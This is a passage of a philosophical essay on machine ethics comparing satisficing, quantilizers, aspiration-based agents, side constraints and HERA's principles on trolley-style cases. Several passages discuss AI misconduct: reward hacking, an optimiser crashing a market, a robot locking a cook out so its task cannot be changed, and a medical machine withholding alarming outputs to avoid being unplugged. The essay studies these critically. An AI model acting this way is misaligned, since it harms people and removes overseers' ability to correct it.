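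Speed doesn't give a robot an archangel's knowledge either, and it can do harm if the robot's model is faulty. Suppose a robot knows of one good plan worth 10. Every other plan is worth 0, but for each there is an independent one-in-a-thousand chance that the model rates it at 20. If the robot examines ten of these plans, it has about a 1 per cent chance of finding an overrated one and choosing it over the good plan. That chance rises to 63 per cent with 1,000 plans and to over 99 per cent with 5,000. A faster robot does worse because it examines more plans and so is more likely to find an overrated one. A robot that knew how often its model erred could distrust surprisingly high totals, which is roughly what people do when they hesitate over a shocking conclusion.

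Some reasons for following rules do not depend on the agent's limits. Mr. Smith can rely on a robot that brings his pills because it promised to, and may find it harder to rely on one that reconsiders every evening whether to bring them. The second robot can include his loss of trust in its total, but it has to estimate that loss correctly each time. Faster processors also would not have got the two robots at door B to door A.

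Hare's two levels therefore still make sense for a machine, but the line between them is in a different place. A designer could run the slow calculations in advance and give the robot the resulting policy to follow during the day. Kanwal and colleagues classify such learned policies under virtue ethics, but the policies would serve equally well as Hare's intuitive level. The robot would also need to recognise when a policy no longer fits, such as when a fire breaks out in a house where the lights are normally kept off to save electricity.

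## Satisficing: permitting what is good enough

Satisficing means accepting any option that is good enough, even if a better one exists. For example, a robot may carry out a plan worth 99 when the best is worth 100. The designer has to decide how low the robot may go, and the limit can be a fixed minimum utility or a fixed distance below the best available option.

### A threshold and a margin

Let T(w) again be the total utility of option w. The threshold rule uses a fixed number t, and the margin rule uses a fixed number d that is not negative:

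threshold rule: w is permissible if and only if T(w) ≥ t

margin rule: w is permissible if and only if T(w) ≥ T(w′) − d for every available alternative w′

The margin rule is the utilitarian principle when d = 0. Suppose a care robot can organise one of four afternoons for the residents, and that t is 6 and d is 2.

| Afternoon | Total | Utilitarian principle | Threshold of 6 | Margin of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
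| Reading aloud | 4 | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Walk in the garden | 7 | forbidden | permissible | forbidden |
| Film | 9 | forbidden | permissible | permissible |
| Concert | 10 | obligatory | permissible | permissible |

Suppose a stomach bug takes 5 points off every afternoon, leaving −1, 2, 4 and 5. The threshold rule then forbids all four, even though the list is finite. The other two rules permit the same afternoons as before. If every afternoon instead gains 5 points, the threshold rule permits all four, including the reading, which nobody much enjoys.

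A modeller can cause the same shifts just by moving the zero point. If the model assigns utilities to both deaths and survivals, the trolley totals are 4 for throwing the switch and −4 for refraining. If it assigns utilities only to deaths, the totals are −1 and −5. A threshold of 0 permits throwing the switch in the first model and permits neither option in the second, though both models describe the same six people.

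The threshold rule therefore needs a meaningful zero point. One candidate is the outcome if the agent does nothing. A threshold of 0 then permits any option that does at least as much good as harm, much like the principle in Berreby and colleagues' program that permits the doctor to use Beta as well as Gamma. But doing nothing always scores 0, so this threshold also permits a lifeguard to watch a child drown. Raising the threshold to 1 forbids that, but it also forbids every option when nobody needs help, because no option then reaches 1.

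The margin rule does not depend on where the zero is set, and on a finite list it always permits the best option. However, it does depend on the unit. If the modeller multiplies the four original totals by ten but keeps the margin at 2, the rule permits only the concert. Requiring 90 per cent of the best total would remove the dependence on the unit but bring back the dependence on the zero. The film just passes at 9 out of 10, but if the modeller adds 100 to every total, the threshold becomes 99 out of 110 and all four afternoons pass.

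Unlike the other rules, a threshold rule conveniently permits or forbids each option regardless of what else is on the list. A bystander who learned that he could derail the empty trolley would still be allowed to throw the switch. The threshold rule also works for the endless list of gifts to the hospital, since it permits any gift above the threshold.

### Simon and the cost of searching

The economist Herbert Simon brought satisficing into the theory of choice with *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Economists had assumed that people know their alternatives and can assign a definite value to every outcome. Simon saw no evidence that people do such calculations in situations of any complexity. He proposed that they sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, look for an alternative whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, and take the first they find. He called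 the dividing line the "aspiration level", a term from psychology.

Jill, the doctor with three drugs, could use this method without probabilities. If her aspiration level is 80, drug A passes, because its value is 90 whichever of the other drugs is the cure. B and C fail because each might kill John. If her level is 95, no drug passes. Simon accepted that his method does not guarantee a solution. He described how people lower their aspirations when the search goes badly, or look for alternatives they had not considered, such as a fourth drug.

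Satisficing can save a lot of effort. Suppose a robot has 1,000 possible routes and 50 are good enough. If it examines them in random order and stops at the first good one, it will examine about 20 on average, whereas it generally has to examine all 1,000 to be sure of finding the best. Simon tried something similar on two chess positions. Eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, and he cut the number he examined to fewer than 100 by looking only for clearly winning positions. That is a rough estimate from only two positions, and it relies on chess players being able to recognise a win.

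The margin rule saves less searching. A robot that has found a route worth 8 can't be sure the route is within 2 of the best until it knows that no route is worth more than 10. It can use an upper bound instead of the exact maximum, and a bound is sometimes easy to find. For example, no route can be shorter than the straight line. If the bound is too high, the robot will keep searching after it has found an acceptable route.

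Somebody also has to set the threshold, and Simon uses the sale of a house to show that setting it well can take as much knowledge as maximising. The seller names an acceptance price each day and takes the best offer above it. To get the highest expected sale price, the seller should set each day's acceptance price to the amount they can expect to get by waiting. Suppose one offer arrives each day for three days, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and the seller must sell by the third day.

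- On day three the seller takes anything, and expects $15,000.
- On day two the acceptance price is therefore $15,000. The seller gets $18,000 a third of the time and $15,000 otherwise, so the expected price is $16,000.
- On day one the acceptance price is $16,000, so only an offer of $18,000 will do.

This seller is a maximiser who uses thresholds, and calculating them requires the probabilities of all future offers. Simon suggests that a seller who doesn't know these probabilities starts with a high threshold and adjusts it as offers come in. He thought this was the kind of rationality people are capable of.

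A utilitarian can consistently keep the utilitarian principle as the criterion of rightness and satisfice as a decision procedure, because searching for the best option takes time and computation. Satisficing also makes plans easier to inspect, since an inspector can compare a plan's total with the threshold without searching every reachable state. But the argument from search applies only until the agent finds the better option. Once the robot has worked out that the film is worth 9 and the concert 10, choosing the film saves no search.

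### Slote and Bradley

The philosopher Michael Slote argued in 1984 that an agent may take the film even then, because morality does not demand the best. In one of his examples, a poor family's car breaks down outside a resort hotel. The manager decides to give them a free cabin and goes through the list only until she finds one that is in good repair and large enough. Slote thinks she acts well, and would have done so even if a better cabin had been just as easy to give.

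Satisficing fits how most people talk about charity. Someone who gives a tenth of their income could usually do more good by giving half, and we would call the larger gift better without calling the smaller one wrong. The utilitarian principle does not allow that distinction, because it requires people to do the most good they can. It also forbids Mr. Smith's robot from fetching a newspaper when the robot could do more good elsewhere. A threshold of 1 would permit the errand.

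The threshold rule would also let the robot make the outcome worse when nobody gains. Suppose fifteen meals are on their way to fifteen hungry people, each meal is worth 1, and the threshold is 10. If the robot does nothing, the total is 15. If it turns back five of the meals and leaves them to rot, five people go hungry, but the total is 10, which is still good enough. A margin of 5 would also permit this. Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, sets out several versions of satisficing and argues that every one permits an agent to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one.

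Simon's reasons for satisficing do not justify the robot in turning back a delivery, since doing so takes more effort than leaving it alone. A ban on active interference would stop the robot, but it would require a distinction between doing and allowing, which the utilitarian principle does not make.

A more natural reply is that perhaps an agent may do less than the best only if doing more would require a real sacrifice from the agent, as giving half one's income does in the charity case. The robot that turns back the meals avoids no sacrifice, so it would not be permitted to do so. Bradley argues that attempts to build sacrifice into the rule fail too, and a simple version does. Suppose a man on the delivery route turns back five meals so that the van won't wake him from a nap. He avoids a sacrifice and the total is still 10, so the rule permits it.

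The obvious repair is to compare the size of the sacrifice with the size of the loss. Samuel Scheffler had proposed something similar in 1982, allowing agents to give extra weight to their own interests, within limits. If the man may multiply his own losses by ten and the nap is worth 0.2, it counts for 2 against the five meals, so he must let them through. If the van were going to crush his foot, a loss of 3 would count for 30, and he could stop it. These answers are sensible, but they depend only on the multiplier. The threshold of 10 no longer has any effect, so the theory no longer satisfices in the original sense.

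Richard Yetter Chappell, in *Satisficing by Effort* (2011), accepts Bradley's argument against utility thresholds and instead limits how much effort morality can demand. The agent must choose the best of the options that stay within that limit. Leaving the meals alone takes no effort, so the agent has to leave them alone.

The example of a fire shows why the limit on effort needs a second requirement alongside it. Suppose the limit is 3 units of effort. Ringing the alarm takes 1 unit and saves four people. Ringing it and then running inside takes 8 units in total, and the rescuer can bring out either one or two more people for the same effort. If the rule only requires agents to do at least as much good as they could with 3 units, bringing out one person is permissible, since five saved is more than four. Yet the rescuer has left somebody behind for no reason. Chappell later added that agents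 must also do at least as much good as they could with the effort they are actually making. Ringing the alarm and staying outside is then permissible, and so is bringing out two people, but bringing out only one is not.

I don't think the problem is solved, because effort is a poor measure of what excuses people. A man may hate his neighbour so much that ringing the alarm for him takes 4 units of willpower. The rule then permits him to let the neighbour burn, but requires a kinder man in the same position to ring the alarm.

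### Whether a machine has a sacrifice to plead

These excuses apply only to agents that have something to lose. A care robot doesn't give up an evening with its family when it helps a stranger, and it needs no willpower to enter a burning house. If none of its options takes any effort, Chappell's rule requires the best one, so for such a machine the rule coincides with the utilitarian principle. Flat batteries and worn joints are losses to the owner and the residents, which the utilitarian total already includes.

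A robot with welfare of its own would be a harder case. Its losses would count in the total like anyone else's, but that alone would not entitle it to give them extra weight. Designers could avoid most of the conflict by not building a robot that minds helping.

However, the robot acts for a person who can object to making sacrifices. Mr. Smith may buy a newspaper with money that would do more good elsewhere. If he may walk to the shop himself instead of volunteering at the hospital, it seems he may also send his robot, since he would lose its services if it were used elsewhere. This is a better case for passing on a permission than Taurek's, in which the owner of the drug would lose nothing by giving it to the five. But the permission applies only where Mr. Smith would otherwise have to make a sacrifice, so the robot still may not turn back other people's meals.

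### Lucas and Comstock's medical machine

Lucas and Comstock, in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, want machines to satisfice for a different reason. They argue that human agents have one overriding duty, to satisfice expected welfare, and that artificial agents have the same duties as human ones. They conclude that a mature machine should be a "satisficing hedonistic act utilitarian". They reject the suggestion that machines have an extra duty to defer to people, because human judgment is prone to prejudice.

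Lucas and Comstock develop the view in contrast to EthEl, the Andersons' design for a robot that reminds an elderly patient, Edith, to take her medicine. EthEl balances Edith's autonomy against her welfare and never overrides a fully autonomous refusal. Lucas and Comstock imagine a successor named HedonMed, which values autonomy only as a means to her happiness. HedonMed finds all the satisficing courses of action and carries out any one of them, even if that occasionally means overriding her. When it lacks the time or information to finish, it falls back on rules of thumb, as Hare recommended for people.

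The difficulty is their definition of satisficing. They count a decision as adequate if it makes some people happier "without costing anyone unhappiness". This sets no threshold for total happiness, so it is closer to the Pareto principle in economics. It gives surprising results for a theory presented as utilitarian. Throwing the trolley switch fails the test because the person on the sidetrack dies. Refraining also fails because it makes nobody happier than they would have been anyway.

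Their medical example raises a similar problem. Paul is in mild pain, Peter will die without the same medicine, and they say a doctor who follows their theory will not hesitate to put Peter first. Whether the test gives this result depends on the starting point. If Paul was going to get the medicine, giving it to Peter makes Paul less comfortable, so it fails. If neither was going to get it, giving it to Peter passes, but so does giving it to Paul, since Peter is no worse off than before. HedonMed may carry out any course that passes, so it could relieve Paul's pain and let Peter die. A rule that compared totals would put Peter first from either starting point.

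Elsewhere Lucas and Comstock favour maximising. They assume that agents should prefer the choice with the best expected consequences overall, and they end by giving machines only the duty to produce the greatest good. Their case for machines closely resembles the Andersons' case for Jeremy, and it supports maximising at least as well as satisficing. Satisficing also saves little search if a machine works out every satisfactory option before acting.

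If HedonMed calculates that a decision would seem so inhumane that everyone would agree to unplug it, it has a decisive reason not to return that decision. Lucas and Comstock present this as a way to keep the machine's decisions consistent with its culture. But alarm at a recommendation is also how doctors would discover a mistake in the machine's utilities, so withholding the most alarming ones would make such mistakes harder to find.

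### Maximising a faulty utility function

Distrust of the utilities gives a third reason not to maximise, independent of search costs and of what morality demands. Write the utility that the machine uses as

U(w) = V(w) + e(w)

where V(w) is the option's true value and e(w) is the error. An agent that picks the highest U is prone to pick overrated options, like the fast robot that examined thousands of plans. If most good options have similar true values, the error decides between them.

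Leaving something out of the score can be worse than random errors like that robot's, because the thing left out may be what makes a high score possible. In *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Jessica Taylor gives the example of a program that has to make money on the stock market and whose objective ignores whether it causes a crash. If crashing the market is the most profitable strategy, a better optimiser is more likely to find it.

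Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, connects this problem with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Engineers call it "reward hacking" when a program collects the reward in a way its designers didn't intend. Roff argues that we should expect this from any agent told to maximise, since the hack is a valid way to follow the instruction. She compares agents that tamper with their own inputs to people who would plug into Nozick's experience machine.

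Her further claim, that such a program is akin to a hedonistic act utilitarian, is less convincing. A reinforcement learner maximises its own reward, whereas a utilitarian has to count everyone, so someone who plugged into the machine and left others to suffer would violate the utilitarian principle. The comparison does hold in that both maximise, and it applies to utilitarian programs to the extent that their utility functions are as incomplete as a reinforcement learner's rewards.

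### Taylor's quantilizer

Taylor's remedy is an agent she calls a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability each action would have if the agent weren't optimising. A designer might get this distribution by recording what people do when they perform the task. *When to use quantilization* defines a q-quantilizer as an agent that ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top proportion q of the base distribution. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top tenth.

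Suppose the base distribution for the stock market contains 10,000 strategies that human traders might use, all equally likely. Of these, 9,000 make a profit of 5 and 999 make a profit of 8. The remaining one makes a profit of 50 by crashing the market, which causes harm of 1,000 that the utility function omits.

| How the agent chooses | Expected profit | Expected hidden harm | Profit minus harm |
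|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 10,000 | 5.30 | 0.10 | 5.20 |
| At random from the top 10 per cent | 8.04 | 1.00 | 7.04 |
| At random from the top 1 per cent | 8.42 | 10.00 | −1.58 |
| The highest profit | 50.00 | 1,000.00 | −950.00 |

Choosing from the top tenth does better than imitating the traders and far better than maximising. Narrowing the choice to the top hundredth adds little profit but multiplies the expected harm by ten.

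The harm has a limit that holds whatever the utility function has left out. A quantilizer discards everything outside the top proportion q and divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If the hidden cost of an action is never negative, it follows that

expected hidden cost for the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected hidden cost under the base distribution

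In the example, the traders' expected harm is 0.10, so the limit for q = 0.1 is 0.10/0.1 = 1.00. The quantilizer's expected harm equals this limit because the crash is always among the top strategies.

The limit is useful only if the base distribution rarely causes harm. If one trader in ten caused crashes, multiplying that risk by ten would allow a crash on every choice. *When to use quantilization* is more optimistic about a base that comes from a human teacher, because teachers may forget to mention some failures but should remember the mistakes they often make themselves. Choosing q well still requires some idea of how much harm the base does. If q is too small, the agent comes close to maximising, and if q = 1, it only imitates the base.

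Risks also add up over many decisions. In the example, the quantilizer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of crashing the market each time it picks a strategy. If it makes 2,000 independent picks, the chance of at least one crash is about 86 per cent, compared with about 18 per cent for an agent that imitates the traders.

A threshold on profit gives much weaker protection. A threshold of 8 permits the 999 ordinary strategies and the crash. An agent that picks among them at random behaves like the quantilizer with q = 0.1, but one that works down a list from the most profitable strategy crashes the market. Both obey the threshold rule, which only determines which strategies are permissible. If the owner raises the threshold to 50, the rule requires the agent to crash the market.

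### Aiming at a target

*Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* goes further and proposes agents without a utility function. It argues that maximising designs assume some objective function would make a very capable machine behave morally, and that this assumption faces serious difficulties. Quantilizers still rank actions by such a function, though they don't maximise it. The paper proposes giving the agent a goal it can fully meet, instead of having it pursue as much as possible of something.

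A target with both an upper and a lower limit can exclude some harmful actions that a threshold would permit. For the trading program, a target profit between 6 and 10 excludes the crash, which makes a profit of 50, even if the program has no information that crashes are harmful. But the target would still permit a strategy that made a profit of 8 and caused the same harm.

A modest target does not guarantee modest means either. Suppose a robot has to deliver exactly twenty meals. With the kitchen open, it has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding. If it locks the cook out so that nobody can change the order, the chance rises to 99 per cent. A robot that maximises its chance of hitting the target will lock the door, however few meals it has to deliver. One that accepts any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance may do either. A designer could add a safety criterion for choosing between acceptable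 plans, for instance that the robot should change as little as possible beyond delivering the meals. The robot would then leave the kitchen open, but only if the criterion counted locking the door as a change.

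## Rights and other constraints

The designer of the meal robot could also forbid it from ever locking people out of rooms, however much a locked door would help the delivery. The philosopher Robert Nozick built a political theory on limits of this kind in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He understood rights as "moral side constraints upon what we may do" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Theory of Rights*, 2022). On this view, an agent may pursue any goal, but only by means that violate nobody's rights.

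A side constraint forbids an agent to violate rights itself, even to prevent more violations by others. Nozick distinguished this from a "utilitarianism of rights", which aims to have as few violations as possible. Suppose a gang will kill five hostages unless a robot kills an uninvolved sixth person. A utilitarianism of rights requires the robot to kill, since one killing is fewer than five, but a side constraint forbids it because the five killings would be the gang's. In Nozick's own example, a mob is rampaging through a town after a crime, and someone could prevent several killings by punishing a man he knows to be innocent, but the man's rights rule this out.

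Like Rawls, Nozick objected to utilitarianism on the grounds that society is not a single person, which philosophers call the separateness of persons. Arneson (2011), in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism*, objects that Nozick moves from the claim that this counts against sacrificing one person for others "to some extent" to the claim that it rules this out "entirely". Perhaps the separateness of persons shows that we should not sacrifice someone for a slightly larger total of welfare, but it doesn't follow that no total is ever large enough. Nozick himself left open whether a constraint could give way to prevent a catastrophe.

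### Filters and penalties

A programmer can write a constraint in two ways, which give the same result in ordinary cases but different results when the stakes are high. Let T(w) again be the total utility of option w, K the set of available options that break no constraint, and n(w) the number of violations the agent itself commits under w.

filter: w is permissible if and only if w is in K and T(w) ≥ T(w′) for every w′ in K

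penalty: w is permissible if and only if T(w) − V × n(w) ≥ T(w′) − V × n(w′) for every available alternative w′

A filter removes options that violate a constraint before the agent compares totals. A penalty keeps every option and subtracts a fixed amount V from its total for each violation. If each death has a utility of −1 and V is 100, one violation lowers an option's total as much as 100 deaths would.

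| Hostages | Refrain | Kill one, after the penalty | Penalty rule | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 | −1 − 100 = −101 | refrain | refrain |
| 101 | −101 | −101 | either | refrain |
| 1,000 | −1,000 | −101 | kill | refrain |

*Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024) describes the view behind a finite penalty as "moderate" deontology. Deontologists hold that duties do not rest mainly on the value of consequences. Moderate deontologists think reasons against harming are much stronger than reasons for benefiting, but not infinitely stronger, so it may be acceptable to kill one person to save a million but not to save one other.

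The penalty has to apply only to the agent's own violations. If it also applied to the gang's, killing would score −1 − 100 = −101 and refraining would score −5 − 500 = −505. The robot would then have to kill, however large V was, because this version of the rule is a utilitarianism of rights.

A filter can remove every option. Suppose a resident has told the robot in confidence that she is ill, and her daughter asks whether she is. The robot may not lie or reveal secrets. It can tell the truth (utility 2), lie (5) or say nothing (1), but the daughter would take silence as a yes. All three options break a constraint, so K, the set of permitted options, is empty. If each violation instead carries a penalty of 100, the totals are −98, −95 and −99, and the robot lies. The designer of a filter needs a fallback for such cases, and a fallback that picks the least bad violation works much like a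 penalty.

Constraints conflict less often if they only prohibit actions and doing nothing breaks none of them. The robot then always has a permitted option, although it might be a terrible one.

Uncertainty makes filters harder to use. As D'Alessandro points out, a ban on any act with some chance of causing serious harm would forbid nearly everything. A limit on the probability, say 1 per cent, lets the robot act, but provides no reason to prefer the less harmful of two acts above the limit, even if one would kill a thousand people and the other would kill everyone. It also treats combinations inconsistently. Two errands that each have an independent 0.8 per cent chance of killing someone are both permitted, but a plan to run both is forbidden because the combined chance is about 1.6 per cent. A penalty avoids this inconsistency because the robot can multiply it by the probability. The expected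 penalty is then 0.8 per cent of the full penalty for each errand and 1.6 per cent for both together.

### HERA's other principles

Several of HERA's principles work as filters. Lindner and colleagues test them on the switch version of the trolley problem and on the footbridge version, in which a trolley is heading for five workers and a big man is standing on a footbridge above the track. The only way to save the five is to push him onto the track, where his body will stop the trolley and he will die.

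Their model scores the deaths and survivals as in the switch case, so pushing has a total utility of 4 and refraining has −4. Pushing itself also has a utility of −1, but the utilitarian principle for plans adds up only the facts in the final state. The principle therefore requires the agent to push, although many people who would throw the switch think pushing is wrong.

The simplest alternative is what Lindner and colleagues call the deontological principle, a ban on intrinsically bad acts. It permits a plan if no action in it has a negative utility. Pulling the lever is permitted because its utility is 0, but pushing is not, because its utility is negative. The principle depends on the utilities of the actions themselves, which the utilitarian principle leaves out, and not on the outcome.

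Do-no-harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. A plan is permissible only if every bad fact in its final state would still hold no matter which of the plan's actions were left out. The one man would live without the pull or the push, so both are forbidden. The definition tests every selection of actions, not just the whole plan, because a robot might free someone's trapped hand and then trap it again. The hand would still be trapped if the whole plan were left out, but it would be free if only the second action were left out, so the plan fails. An older version by Weld and Etzioni (1994) would allow the plan because the hand was trapped to begin with.

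The Asimovian principle, based on Asimov's first law of robotics, also forbids the agent to let harm happen. A plan is impermissible if its final state contains a bad fact that another available plan would have prevented. In the switch case, refraining would prevent the one death and pulling would prevent the five, so neither option is permissible. The same is true in the footbridge case. Because the principle applies to each harm separately, regardless of size, it would also forbid both options if one led to a bruise and the other to many deaths.

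No-instrumental-harm allows bad side effects but forbids using harm as a means. The program deletes only the bad effect from the plan's actions and checks whether the plan still achieves its goal. If the man on the sidetrack survived, the five would still be safe, so his death is a side effect. If the man on the footbridge did not end up dead on the track, the trolley would hit the five, so pushing him is forbidden. The program may have to delete several effects at once. In a room lit by a lamp and a candle, an object stays visible if only one goes out, so the program must delete both lights to show that light was the means of seeing it.

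The principle of double effect combines these ideas in five conditions:

1. The act is good or neutral in itself.
2. The agent intends no bad consequence.
3. The agent intends some good consequence.
4. No bad consequence is a means to the good one.
5. The good consequences outweigh the bad ones, so that the total is above zero.

Throwing the switch meets all five conditions when the bystander wants to save the workers. A bystander who throws it out of hatred for the man on the sidetrack violates the condition against bad intentions, even though the same people live and die. Pushing the man off the bridge violates two conditions, because the act is bad in itself and his death is the means of saving the workers.

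The table gives the verdicts, with the false belief in Mr. Smith's case scored at −1 and the lie itself at 0. The verdicts on the trolley cases and the double-effect verdict on lying come from Lindner and colleagues, and the others follow from the definitions.

| Principle | Throw the switch | Push the man | Lie to Mr. Smith | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | permitted | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
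| Ban on bad acts | permitted | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| Do-no-harm | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |
| Asimovian | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| No-instrumental-harm | permitted | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |
| Double effect | permitted | forbidden | forbidden | unclear |

The last entry is unclear because Lindner and colleagues classify refraining in two ways in their paper on HERA. Their table lists it as something the principle cannot judge, since refraining causes nothing, but they call it permissible when they discuss the trolley and the lie.

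The verdicts on lying change if the modeller moves the −1 from the false belief to the act of lying. The ban on bad acts now forbids the lie. Do-no-harm and no-instrumental-harm permit it because the outcome no longer contains a bad fact. The Asimovian principle goes from forbidding the lie to requiring it, since honesty would leave Mr. Smith in avoidable ill health. Double effect forbids the lie in both models, in the first because the lie achieves its goal through a bad false belief, and in the second because the act itself is bad. Having several conditions is useful here because a modeller may be unsure whether the badness belongs to the lie or to the false belief.

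### Causes, means and persons

Under HERA's test of causation, a robot doesn't cause a harm that would have happened anyway. Throwing the biggest passenger overboard in the boat dilemma therefore doesn't cause his death, so the principle of double effect permits it.

That reasoning may be acceptable on a sinking boat, but it also permits worse acts. Suppose a patient will certainly die tonight, and a surgical robot kills him at noon so that his heart can save someone else. He is dead in the final state whether or not the robot acts, so do-no-harm permits the killing. No-instrumental-harm forbids it, because the transplant depends on his being dead at noon. Lindner and colleagues use an abstract example with the same pattern to show that a plan can pass do-no-harm and still use harm as a means.

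The test for means also has a weakness, because its result can depend on how the modeller divides up the facts. HERA's footbridge model treats the man's position and his death as a single fact, "dead on the track", but his body would stop the trolley even if he survived. If a modeller entered "on the track" and "dead" as separate facts, deleting the death would leave the five safe, and no-instrumental-harm would permit the push. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Double effect would still forbid the push in HERA, but only because the modeller has also marked pushing as a bad act.

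Lindner and Bentzen's Kantian principle permits an act if everyone whom the agent treats as a means is also treated as an end. Treating someone as an end requires that some goal of the act benefits them and none harms them. Lindner and Bentzen offer two readings of "treated as a means". On the narrower reading, it applies to people affected by something that helps bring about the goal. The man on the sidetrack is not affected in this way, so throwing the switch is permissible. On the wider reading, it applies to everyone affected by any direct consequence of the act, including the man. Throwing the switch is then forbidden because he gains nothing from the goal.

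The man on the footbridge counts as a means on both readings, and none of the agent's goals benefits him, so the agent may not push him. But the formula permits lying to Mr. Smith, because the goal of the lie is his own health. Kant would have rejected this result, since he held that the duty not to lie has no exceptions. The formula protects people from being used for others' benefit but gives them little protection from a robot that deceives them for their own good.

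### Where double effect sets zero

The fifth condition of double effect looks like a weak form of the utilitarian principle, since it requires only that the total be good, not that it be the best possible. For example, if the bystander could derail the empty trolley and save all six people, double effect would still permit throwing the switch.

The condition also depends on where zero is set, whereas adding the same number to every total never changes a utilitarian verdict. Suppose ten people died in an earlier accident on the line, and the modeller includes their deaths as −10. Throwing the switch then totals 4 − 10 = −6, and refraining totals −4 − 10 = −14. Throwing it is still better by 8, so the utilitarian principle requires it. Double effect for plans forbids it because the final state's total is below zero, even though nobody at the switch can do anything about the earlier deaths.

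The version for single actions adds up only what the act itself causes, so the earlier accident does not affect it. But its result still depends on how the modeller scores survival. If each death counts as −10 and each survival as +1, throwing the switch totals −10 + 5 = −5, so double effect forbids it. Refraining totals 1 − 50 = −49, so the utilitarian principle still requires the bystander to throw the switch.

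A designer could remove the problem by requiring the act to have a higher total than doing nothing. Throwing the switch passes this test under all three sets of numbers.

### Utility among the remaining options

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, also combine constraints with utility, but they keep the requirement to maximise. They judge an action together with the agent's reasons for it, which they call an action plan. In their version, an agent must be able to believe rationally that

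u(action) ≥ u(alternative) for every available alternative that passes two other tests

The agent first rules out actions that fail the tests of generalisation and respect for autonomy, then applies the utilitarian principle to those that remain. Kim and colleagues defend all three requirements on deontological grounds, as conditions for an agent's reasons to be coherent. On their view, reasons that justify an act for one agent must justify it for any agent to whom they apply.

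Generalisation requires that an agent's reasons could still hold if everyone with those reasons acted on them. Suppose someone steals a watch because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone in his position stole, the shop would improve its security and he could no longer get away with it, so the theft fails the test. Using an ambulance's siren on every trip merely to arrive sooner also fails, because drivers would learn to ignore sirens. An act utilitarian could allow the siren on one quiet trip, where it might save time and do no harm. Kim and colleagues exclude that option before anyone compares utilities, much as a rule utilitarian might.

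Respect for autonomy forbids an agent from interfering with other people's ethical action plans without their informed consent. It still permits some coercion. For example, if a pedestrian steps into the road without noticing a car, a bystander may pull her back, because she planned to cross only if no car was coming.

The facts for these tests come from observation. For example, whether a self-driving car may push into traffic without waiting for a gap depends partly on whether local drivers expect it, because surprising them is dangerous. Kim and colleagues would let a machine learn such facts from people, but not its principles, because how people behave doesn't show how they should behave. They cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and began to repeat their racist remarks.

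They illustrate autonomy with a pedestrian who dashes in front of a car while another car follows closely. If the driver fails to brake, the pedestrian will die or suffer serious injury, which is inconsistent with whatever he was planning to do. Braking might cause a crash, but it is possible that the car behind will stop in time. Braking therefore respects everyone's autonomy and failing to brake doesn't, so braking is the only permissible option and there are no utilities to compare.

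However, the test depends on what is possible and ignores how likely it is, so a tiny change in one probability can reverse the verdict. Suppose the following vehicle is a minibus with ten people in it, and braking has a 90 per cent chance of killing them all. The driver must still brake, although this means nine expected deaths instead of one. Now suppose the pedestrian has a 1 per cent chance of jumping clear unhurt. Failing to brake is then also consistent with his plans, so both options pass and utility decides between them. The expected deaths are 9 for braking and 0.99 for not braking, so the driver must not brake.

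The autonomy test is also hard to apply to the trolley problem. Read literally, it rules out both of the bystander's options. Throwing the switch is inconsistent with the plans of the man on the sidetrack, and refraining is inconsistent with the plans of the five, just as failing to brake is inconsistent with the pedestrian's plans.

### Forbidding a killing that would prevent five

Constraints face a more basic objection, called the paradox of deontology, which D'Alessandro traces to Samuel Scheffler's 1982 work. If killing an innocent person is so terrible, it seems irrational to forbid one such killing when it would prevent five others.

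According to D'Alessandro, the most popular reply is that constraints are agent-relative. They forbid each agent from doing certain things and do not set a goal that all agents share. The robot has a duty not to kill, and so does the gang. This reply shows that the constraint is consistent, but a critic can still ask why each agent should care so much about its own record.

The question is harder when the agent itself would commit all the violations. Suppose a robot learns that a faulty update will make it kill five people tomorrow, and that it can prevent this only by killing a technician today. Some philosophers, including Michael Otsuka, think an agent may have to commit the smaller violation to avoid committing larger ones later. Others think the constraint applies at each moment, so the robot may not kill the technician today, whatever it will do tomorrow.

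Another reply focuses on the victim instead of the agent. Frances Kamm argued that a rule permitting us to kill one person to prevent five killings would make everybody, including the five, someone whom others may kill for a good enough purpose. On her view, the constraint gives all six a higher status, even if more of them die. A utilitarian can answer that people also have a status as beings whom others must save, and that the constraint lowers this status.

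Another argument for a constraint against sacrificing others starts from the permission not to sacrifice oneself. Permission to refuse to jump is worth little to the man on the footbridge if anyone may push him once he refuses. Scheffler accepted the permission without the constraint, which is consistent, since a person can be free to refuse something that others are free to impose. But then whether the man is sacrificed depends on who is stronger.

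In Richard Yetter Chappell's version of the objection, someone who refuses to kill should surely hope that fewer people kill, and denying this seems to treat the constraint as unimportant. An agent can share that hope and still refuse to kill, but it may then wish that somebody else would push the man.

Utilitarians also have a reason to build constraints into a machine. If a robot would kill one person to prevent five killings, a gang could make it kill anyone by threatening five others. The threat would be pointless if the gang knew the robot would never kill in response. This supports including a constraint in the robot's decision procedure, but leaves open whether killing the one would be right if the threat were real and nobody would ever hear about the killing.

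### Rewriting a constraint as a ranking

Some consequentialists reply that constraints are compatible with maximising. They argue that for any plausible moral theory, outcomes can be ranked so that choosing the best one gives the same verdicts as the theory. Philosophers call constructing such a ranking consequentialising, and the book chapter *Going Algorithmic* explains how it works.

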